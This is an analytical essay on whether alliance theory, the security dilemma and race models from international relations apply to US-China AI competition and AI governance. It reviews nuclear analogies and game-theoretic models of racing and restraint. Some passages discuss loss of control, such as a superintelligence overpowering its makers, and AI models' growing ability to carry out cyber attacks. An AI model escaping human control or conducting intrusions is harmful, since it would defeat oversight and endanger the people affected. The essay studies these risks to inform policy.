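# Can AI governance be modelled on the alliances and security regimes of states?

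## What the comparison between AI and interstate security claims

International relations is the study of how states deal with one another. In one branch, security studies, scholars try to explain why states arm, whom they side with, and when rivals agree to restrain themselves. AI governance is a much younger field. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe gives the term two senses: the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and the aspiration that these should promote good decisions. Writers on AI governance have borrowed a great deal from international relations, and how much of that borrowing is justified is an open question.

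The question is now practical because governments and companies talk about AI in the vocabulary of security. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration wants to turn the country's lead into "an enduring global alliance" and to stop "our adversaries" from free-riding on American work. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. Harvey (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO* that in January 2026 Amodei had likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

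Proposals for restraint draw on the same history. In June 2026 Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of missiles, as an example of rivals learning to check on each other. The company also expects AI to be much harder to check, as Goldstein (2026) notes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training. American and Chinese experts in a long-running dialogue want a military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

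It matters whether the comparison is sound, because a government that believes it is in an arms race will refuse bargains it would accept in a commercial contest.

### Anarchy, and three views of it

Scholars of international relations call the basic condition of states anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. In Dafoe's account, this leaves force as everyone's last resort. The consequences he lists include about $2 trillion a year in military spending and some 2,000 nuclear warheads on high alert. Governments can agree that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still fail to reduce the world's arsenal to a few hundred weapons.

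Anarchy also explains why states care about how much power they have compared with others. Suppose a deal would make one country ten percent richer and its rival five percent richer. Two firms in the same country would both sign such a deal, since the courts stop either from using its gains to seize the other's property. States have no such court to protect them, so the one that gains less has to consider what its rival will do with the difference, and it may turn down a deal that would have made it richer.

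AI makes this worry more serious. Dafoe classes it as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, is an input to a great many other activities. Some of these technologies are important to military and industrial strength, and Dafoe argues that a state almost has to possess their mature forms to be a great power.

Scholars disagree about what follows from anarchy. Realists, of whom Kenneth Waltz is the best known, think that it pushes states to look after themselves and watch the distribution of power, whatever their form of government. On this view, agreements last only as long as they suit the powerful. Institutionalists such as Robert Keohane accept that states are self-interested and unpoliced, but argue that rules and organisations can still make cooperation worthwhile by giving states information about one another and by making cheating harm a state's later dealings. Constructivists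 think that anarchy has no fixed consequences, because states act on their ideas of who is a friend and who is an enemy. The United States, for example, worries little about Britain's nuclear warheads but a good deal about North Korea's smaller stock.

Constructivists have some striking evidence in the case of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with many industry insiders among its members. In 2021 the commission warned Americans about China's progress and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. People with a commercial stake in a race helped persuade the government that a race existed. A realist can accept all of this and still reply that China's progress would worry Washington whether or not anyone called it a race.

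### The actors and what they hold

The United States and China are well ahead of other states in AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal credits the United States with forty notable AI models in 2024, China with fifteen and Europe with three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had about 15 percent.

A handful of other places do not lead in AI models but matter because each can withhold something the leaders need for their chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and Dafoe notes that Washington has worked to keep those machines out of China. TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates the manufacture of the chips. South Korea supplies memory chips, and Japan supplies materials and equipment.

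Frontier developers are the companies or state bodies that train the most capable models of their time. In the United States they are private, and Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. By contrast, the government paid for the research behind the atomic bomb and owned the result.

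Private companies are still subject to national law. Goldstein recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it. But a government can command a company without understanding its models. Chatham House observes that governments lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to evaluate private models independently, so they depend on what developers choose to report.

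These actors compete with two very different resources, compute and model weights. Compute is the computing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient in a frontier model. It is physical and scarce, and an inspector could in principle count it. Training turns compute and data into weights, the long list of numbers that determines how a model responds to any input. Because weights are only a file, anyone who copies them and has enough chips to run them has the model.

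Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. Chinese developers have favoured such releases, and The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promoted them in July 2026 when he launched an international AI organisation to rival Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models.

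### Three claims, and how to test them

People who compare AI with interstate security may be claiming any of three things, and they often slide from one to the next.

The most modest claim is that security theory accurately describes current AI competition because governments and developers face the same incentives as the actors in the theory. One can check this claim against present conditions.

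A predictive claim, about how the competition will develop, needs more than a good fit between the two cases, because the same condition can lead to very different outcomes. The international system was anarchic in 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, and just as anarchic in 1987, when they signed the missile treaty that Anthropic now cites. Chatham House forecasts that lasting governance of AI may emerge only in response to a crisis. That forecast depends on much more than anarchy: the American government prefers to shield its industry, the Chinese government will not let outsiders see confidential weights, and international bodies have no power to enforce anything. If one of those conditions changes, the forecast changes too.

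Prescriptive claims are about which institutions to build. They depend on judgments about what works and which drawbacks are worth accepting, so people who agree on the description can still disagree about the prescription. Scher and colleagues start from the lack of trust between Washington and Beijing and conclude that an agreement must include verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, starts from the same distrust and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, as the institute says the Soviet Union did on nuclear arms control, while American companies would obey the law. The two disagree about whether inspection can substitute for trust, and more evidence that the countries are rivals will not settle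 that question.

Testing an analogy means listing what the original model assumes about the actors, the thing they compete over, and enforcement, then checking each assumption against the new case. A failed assumption invalidates the analogy only if the conclusion depends on it.

The phrase "arms race" implies that governments decide how much to build, whereas in AI companies make most of those decisions, within limits that governments set. It also implies that the rivals are accumulating weapons, which each side can count and which matter mainly in comparison with the other side's. That description fits AI poorly. Dafoe points out that most of the geopolitical activity concerns supply chains, infrastructure, scientific capability and prestige, and prefers to speak of strategic technology competition. The rivals may also have different goals. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes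 that there is a single finish line, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing along other lines, partly because of the constraints on their industry.

The model requires that nobody can enforce a bargain between the competitors. This is true of the United States and China, but not of OpenAI and Anthropic, because the American government can enforce a bargain between them if it wants to.

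Some lessons from interstate security apply to AI more easily than others. The conclusion that rivals who fear falling behind will cut corners on safety applies even where no weapons are involved. Dafoe gives the examples of Boeing's 737 MAX and Uber's attempt to catch up in self-driving cars. A treaty that capped each side's holdings, as nuclear treaties capped warheads, would need something to count. Chips might be countable, but it is hard to see how a model's abilities could be.

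### What scholars take from nuclear history

The comparison with nuclear weapons is especially common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), by a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 English-language pieces that draw lessons for AI from a nuclear case or theory, found by searching academic databases and the web. Some study the early years of the technology, and others its place in national strategy. Others look for models for international institutions or deal with domestic safety regulation.

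Several of these works propose controlling the inputs to AI, as the non-proliferation system does for nuclear weapons. That system monitors enriched uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs one or the other, and the proposal is to monitor advanced chips because frontier models need them. The comparison partly holds, since chips are tangible and come from few suppliers. Hatz reports two weaknesses, which Sastry and colleagues, who develop the idea at length, also concede. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear materials because they give off no radiation. The release of weights also has no direct nuclear parallel, because it gives others the model itself, whereas people with a published bomb design would still have to build the bomb.

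Scholars also borrow the bargain behind the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", would share the benefits of AI with states that regulate it and would restrict the supply of chips to those that don't. Other scholars adapt deterrence theory.

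The most optimistic writers in the survey study domestic safety rules. They want developers to show that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as modern nuclear safety regulation requires, and they look to nuclear law for rules on liability and accident reporting. There is good reason for their optimism, because a national regulator has authority over the companies it regulates, so this part of nuclear history does not involve anarchy.

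Scholars mostly reject the approaches that failed with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues see no comparable shared understanding about AI. Secrecy also failed when Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Toby Ord infers that no AI project should put off its safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve its lead.

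Many writers want an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. Most of the analyses also stress the obstacles: software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private companies play a much larger part in AI, and the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. No event has produced agreement about the dangers of AI as Hiroshima did for the bomb.

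Hatz concludes that such differences do less harm to the analogy than its critics suppose, because nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and a wider sense of what is politically possible even if the two technologies are not closely alike. That seems right about concepts and political imagination, but it is too generous about warnings. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if whatever caused it is present again, and someone has to defend that similarity from a single case. Hatz's selection also matters, because the survey left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case and works that made no recommendation, which made it less likely to include writers who think the comparison useless.

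The nuclear model has weakened since most of these works appeared. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the NPT's review conference that year ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers a return to the treaties of the superpower era unlikely now that there are three nuclear "peers". It suggests there may be more room for agreement on the use of AI in nuclear forces than on other questions about either technology.

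## The security dilemma and the AI race

Under anarchy, each state has to see to its own safety, and much of what it does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Jervis (1978) gives the standard account of this security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Within a country, people can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain once needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off trade, so Germany had reason to worry about it whatever Britain intended.

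The security dilemma can lead two states that only want to keep what they have to arm against each other, because each takes the other's precautions as a sign of hostility. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told senators that no country had cause to fear the new NATO treaty unless it was planning an attack. A government that thinks this way will hear any objection as an admission of guilt. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that they took Hitler for a statesman with limited grievances.

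Anarchy is constant, but the dilemma is worse at some times than at others, and Jervis explains the difference with two variables. One is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If it takes more than a dollar of defences to offset a dollar of attacking forces, both sides will keep buying arms. If striking first gives an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted. The other variable is whether offensive and defensive postures look different. A state can build a line of forts without much alarming its neighbours because forts cannot be used to invade, whereas tanks can be used for both attack and defence.

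| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible ways to be safe |
| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can identify one another and get warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the worst of these cases. Its governments expected quick victories for the attacker, and that belief was enough to produce the dilemma, even though trenches and machine guns turned out to give the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis's example of the safest case is a world in which both superpowers keep their nuclear missiles on submarines. Such missiles are hard to find and of little use against the other side's submarines, so each side could add to its own without threatening the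 other's ability to retaliate.

### Attack and defence in AI

The offence-defence balance in AI is unsettled, and most of the evidence comes from cyber security. Models have certainly become better at attacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that within eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says that in July British and American government evaluators reported that the strongest closed models completed an intrusion scenario six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, completed it once in ten.

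Those figures describe attackers only, and defenders have AI too. In a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 percent, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The report also gives a structural argument for each side: an attacker needs only one critical flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them, but an attacker usually has to complete several steps, and the defender can catch the intrusion at any of them.

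*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested the balance between attack and defence by entering AI agents in live contests where each side attacks the other's systems while keeping its own running. It found no statistically significant difference between attackers' and defenders' success when a defence counted as successful only if the service stayed available. This is useful evidence against the idea that attackers must always win. As the paper acknowledges, it is weaker evidence about real networks, where a hospital, for example, may take months to install a patch. The balance may be worse in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage there and that AI may increase it.

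Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect regional wars to speed up military competition in AI by showing what works on the battlefield. They think this could make war between great powers more likely, depending partly on whether the new technologies favour attack or defence.

The evidence on the second variable is clearer, and it is discouraging. A model that can find software flaws can be used either to patch them or to exploit them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders should build agents that attack their own systems, to learn what an enemy would do. If that is good advice, a state preparing only to defend itself will have an attacker's tools, and its rivals won't be able to tell whether it plans to attack. General-purpose models make the problem worse, since a hospital, a software company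 and an army can all use the same weights.

AI therefore belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, but it is unclear which column it belongs in. His offence-defence balance concerns conquest, and a state can suffer many successful cyber attacks and still govern itself. The more harm a state can absorb, the longer it can wait before reacting to a rival. The Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while the programme's advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Much of the argument about AI is likewise about how bad it would be to come second.

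### The trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory makes that argument more precise. Suppose states A and B must each choose between restraint and racing, and each ranks the outcomes by its own interests. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a trust dilemma, which Jervis calls the stag hunt after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together will catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others should still go for the rabbit. Likewise, a state that doubts its rival will cooperate should not cooperate either.

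If A believes that B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better for A only if *p* is above 2/3, which means A must put the chance that B will race below one third.

That threshold depends on the payoffs. If joint racing becomes more dangerous, so that its payoff falls from 2 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/2. The threshold also falls to 1/2 if the payoff of joint racing stays at 2 but the payoff of restraint against a racing rival rises from 0 to 1, which a state achieves by making itself harder to exploit. In general, the threshold is L / (G + L), where G is what a state gains by choosing restraint over racing when its rival is restrained, and L is what it loses by choosing restraint over racing when its rival races.

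Now return to the original numbers and raise the payoff from racing alone to 5.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2 when each could have had 4. If they play only once, trust doesn't help, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

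A third possibility is that joint racing is so destructive that it is worse than being left behind. If joint racing is worth −1 and racing alone is worth 3, restraint is always better. If racing alone is worth 5, the states are playing Chicken. Each would back down if it were sure the other wouldn't, so each tries to convince the other that it won't back down.

So two people can agree that an AI race is dangerous, and that China and the United States distrust each other, and still disagree about whether the race is avoidable. This can happen because one thinks winning it alone is worth 3 and the other thinks 5, or because they agree on every payoff but differ over *p*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the remark as an example of the view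 it disputes.

### Racing at the expense of safety

The states in Jervis's security dilemma endanger one another. An AI developer may also endanger itself and everyone else if it wins the race by skimping on precautions and then loses control of what it has built. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first formal model of this problem.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

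A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The variable *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. They do this for three situations, which differ in what the teams know about capabilities. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

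| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Risk also falls when differences in skill decide the race (high μ), because a team then gains little by cutting corners.

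Surprisingly, more information can make the race more dangerous. In the last row, two hostile teams take full precautions when they know nothing about where they stand, but run a 42 percent risk of disaster when they know exactly. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take risks too, or lose its lead. The second row is an exception, because at lower enmity public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is safer than either.

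These results depend on the teams choosing once, without being able to respond to one another. They also depend on a limit to how bad disaster can be, since a team with an enmity of 1 considers disaster no worse than losing the race. The later models relax both assumptions.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from 2026, reaches a similarly bleak conclusion about companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. If the market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

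### Whether restraint can serve a state's own interest

In the models discussed so far, the competitors always race, and the question is how carefully. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask whether states should want to race at all. They argue against the proposal for an American crash programme, like the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept the proposal's premises for the sake of argument and try to show that those premises count against it.

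The first premise is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a very rapid leap, because rivals could match or obstruct gradual progress. They add that the system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. The second premise is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care above all about survival.

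The race creates three dangers. The first is war, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. The builder could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could try to work in secret, but data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

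Another danger is loss of control. A machine that could overpower a great power's armed forces could also overpower its makers, and the rapid leap on which the argument depends would leave little time to learn how to control it. The last danger is that the few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over China, which conflicts with the project's aim of protecting liberal democracy.

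Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which they illustrate with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint against a racing rival. (Their printed table matches this order only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. As they note, verification could therefore be far from perfect and still be enough.

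These numbers are only illustrative, however, and another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it cares only about survival and counts Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, it will build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Both examples are trust dilemmas, but restraint requires almost no trust in the first and a great deal in the second. Which is closer to the truth depends on how likely the dangers are, and Katzke and Futerman decline to take a position on the likelihood of losing control.

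Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on their second premise, because a state that wanted supremacy for its own sake might prefer racing alone to joint restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. They point out that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and that Beijing and Moscow have reason to find this threatening. If the first premise fails and progress is gradual, the arguments on both sides lose their urgency. Countries would then compete for a general technological lead. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this competition from a race to superintelligence and do not oppose it.

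*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out how bad a catastrophe must be before a moratorium serves each state's interest. In its model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race. Pausing is safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI experts. Winning safely is worth 1, and catastrophe brings a loss of C, which can be much larger than 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory.

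The outcome also depends on how much of the prize the winner keeps and on how uncertain the technology is. For two states of equal capability, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these results:

| Assumptions | Both race if C is | Trust dilemma if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage cut to 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
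| Winner takes all, uncertainty doubled | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| As in the first row, but racing carries a 5% risk | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | above 5.2 |

Unequal capability can undermine a moratorium. When C is 3 under the assumptions of the first row, equally capable states are in a trust dilemma. But if one state has a lead big enough to win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike, it will pause whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard will race, because the leader's pause is its best chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. It suggests that a government hoping for a moratorium should not assume that a large lead will help it get one.

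Most people would surely consider human extinction more than nine times as bad as winning a technology race is good, yet governments are not pausing. The most likely reason is that the model leaves out a belief many governments probably hold, that they can go much faster at little extra risk. In the model, a state gains speed only by taking risks, and in strict proportion to them, so a nearly safe race would bring almost no advantage.

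Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is thin, consisting largely of open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, before the White House declared a race for global dominance. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition on superintelligence that the paper defends as feasible.

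Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also found that the game can change with the model's assumptions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two games in one model that includes the returns on AI before AGI arrives and states' beliefs about costs and timing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate during development, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

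### Rivals who can watch and respond

Real competitors choose repeatedly, watching each other and adjusting. Jervis noted that even a prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt if the players expect to keep meeting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this kind of repeated interaction between two companies, and they think the results might extend to the United States and China.

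Each company can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the leading company moves further beyond it.

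A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster would occur if both companies raced from the safe level.

When the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not, because the danger is too small to outweigh the growth that both companies would give up by slowing down. When the danger is above (1 − *g*)α, it no longer makes sense to race forever, even against a rival that does. Between the two values, racing and restraint can each be an equilibrium, as in a trust dilemma. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, that middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.9, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.2, and much smaller dangers are enough to support restraint.

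In this model, a prudent leader has to wait at the safe level while its rival catches up, and then the two advance together. An American government whose policy is to stay ahead would find that hard to accept. In the middle range, whether the leader waits also depends on its rival. If the rival is a company determined to race, a leader that slows down loses its lead and gains only a brief period of safety.

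Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when companies delay releasing new models. A company that abandons restraint can then build a lead before anyone notices, and the longer the delay, the bigger the lead. When the danger is moderate, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, but it can survive any delay when the danger is great.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance was safest, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. In the earlier one, teams learn how capable their rivals are and can respond only by changing how much risk they take. In the later one, a company learns whether its rival has kept to a safe pace and can retaliate if it hasn't, so the prospect of discovery discourages cheating. Together, the results support verification that confirms a rival's restraint but reveals as little as possible about how close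 it is to winning.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that both companies can tell what the safe level is. Two companies that wanted restraint could still come into conflict if one thought the safe level was higher than the other did, and each would then think the other was cheating.

### Whether it is an arms race

All these models assume some kind of race, but Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has long objected to calling it an arms race. In the technical sense, rivals in an arms race build up their forces in response to each other, and their military spending grows unusually fast. Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that AI doesn't fit this description, because it is a general-purpose technology and military spending has not grown at the rate of real arms races. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said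 AI made up about 1 percent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the organisation that learns to use the technology well.

He still sees risks in the competition. In Foreign Affairs (2019) he had already warned that the perception of a race could lead every country to rush to deploy unsafe systems. He has since told TIME that a lack of coordination could still lead to a dangerous arms race.

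Scharre is right about the term, but the security dilemma doesn't depend on it. One of Jervis's examples is a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a railway and Russia didn't, Britain would be safer. If Russia built one alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and be as secure as before. The memorandum recommended building. As Jervis points out, it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

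Like AI, railways were a general-purpose technology, and they alarmed neighbouring states because they could carry troops as well as freight. A small military budget would not have reassured those neighbours. It would not reassure a government worried about frontier AI either, because private companies pay for most of it and the government will look at their data centres.

AI's many other uses may even make the dilemma harder to escape. Countries that race also get better medicines and software, which raises the payoff from racing whether or not the rival races. In the trust dilemma above, adding half a point to both racing payoffs raises the confidence a state needs to choose restraint from 67 percent to 83 percent. If the increase is a full point, no degree of confidence makes restraint the better choice. Katzke and Futerman answer that a ban on superintelligence alone would leave the civilian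 benefits of AI largely intact. This answer works only if states can tell a project to build superintelligence from other AI development, and can stop one without stopping the other.

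## How states and firms sort into trusting groups

In a trust dilemma, a state's trust in its rival often depends on how the rival treats third parties, because a country that arms your enemy is hard to trust whatever it promises. Over time, these judgments can sort a system of states into groups.

A trust cluster is a set of actors who expect restraint and honest dealing from one another but not from outsiders. Actors can take the same side without forming a trust cluster. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together but did not trust each other much. Researchers have far better records of alliances, wars and votes than of trust, so most of their theories explain who sides with whom.

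### Friends, enemies and two camps

In 1946 the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people like those who share their attitude to a third party and dislike those who don't. Later researchers turned this idea into structural balance theory. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory's development. Each relationship gets a sign, plus for friendship and minus for enmity, and a group of three is balanced if its signs multiply to a plus. Three friends are therefore balanced, as are two friends with a common enemy. A group is unbalanced if one member is friends with two others who are enemies of each other, or if all three are enemies. According to the theory, unbalanced groups are unstable. A state whose friends are enemies of each other will be under pressure to drop one of them, so a friend's enemy tends to become an enemy.

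If every pair of actors is either friendly or hostile, and every group of three is balanced, the system has at most two camps. Any actor shares a camp with all its friends, and all its enemies are in the other.

- Two of its friends must be friends with each other, or it would be friends with two enemies.
- Two of its enemies must also be friends with each other, or all three would be enemies.
- A friend and an enemy of the first actor must be enemies, or the friend would be friends with two enemies.

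The second step is the weakest, since three states can all be hostile to one another for decades. In a weaker version of the theory, such groups are stable and there can be any number of hostile camps. The forecast that every country will end up in either an American or a Chinese AI camp depends on the stronger version.

In *Structural balance of alliance and rivalry networks in international relations*, Oishi and Sakuwa (2020) tested the theory on each year from 1816 to 2009. They marked a pair of states with a plus if the two had an offensive or defensive alliance, and with a minus if the two regarded each other as enemies. They also gave a minus to pairs that were both allies and enemies. They then compared each year's network with 1,000 versions made by randomly shuffling the signs among the same pairs.

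From 1816 to 1866 and from 1942 to 2009, balanced groups were significantly more common than chance would produce. In the years between, which include the approach to both world wars, there was no clear difference from chance. Oishi and Sakuwa connect these changes to German unification, which merged many small states that had been close allies, and to the Western alliance absorbing West Germany, Italy and Japan after the Second World War. They infer that in the middle period states mostly dealt with one another over bilateral issues, with little regard for third parties.

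The theory also did better at predicting new ties than the end of old ones. In the first and last periods, when a new tie completed a group of three, the group was usually balanced. But unbalanced groups were rarely more likely than chance to break up. A country that is friendly with both the United States and China may therefore stay that way for a long time.

Other tests are also mixed. *Partitioning signed networks* (2018) found that a division into two factions explains much of the pattern of alliances and military disputes. However, it found no steady movement towards balance, and its results better supported the weaker version of the theory. Vaccario and colleagues describe some evidence from companies, in a study of biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms between 1996 and 2006 where collaboration led to more collaboration and conflict to more conflict, until the industry had separated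 into cooperative and hostile parts. They conclude that balance is "a lens rather than a law", which seems fair.

Two armed blocs can be perfectly balanced, so balance does not mean peace. In one model in the review, strengthening the pull towards balance eventually tips the system from peace into general war, and peace returns only after the pull falls well below that level. The historical evidence for such jumps is only suggestive, but the model gives a reason to worry about policies that press every country to choose a side.

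### Landscape theory

Structural balance theory starts from existing friendships and enmities. In *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation*, Axelrod and Bennett (1993) instead try to predict which actors will side together from what is known about each pair. They assume that leaders are short-sighted and change course one step at a time.

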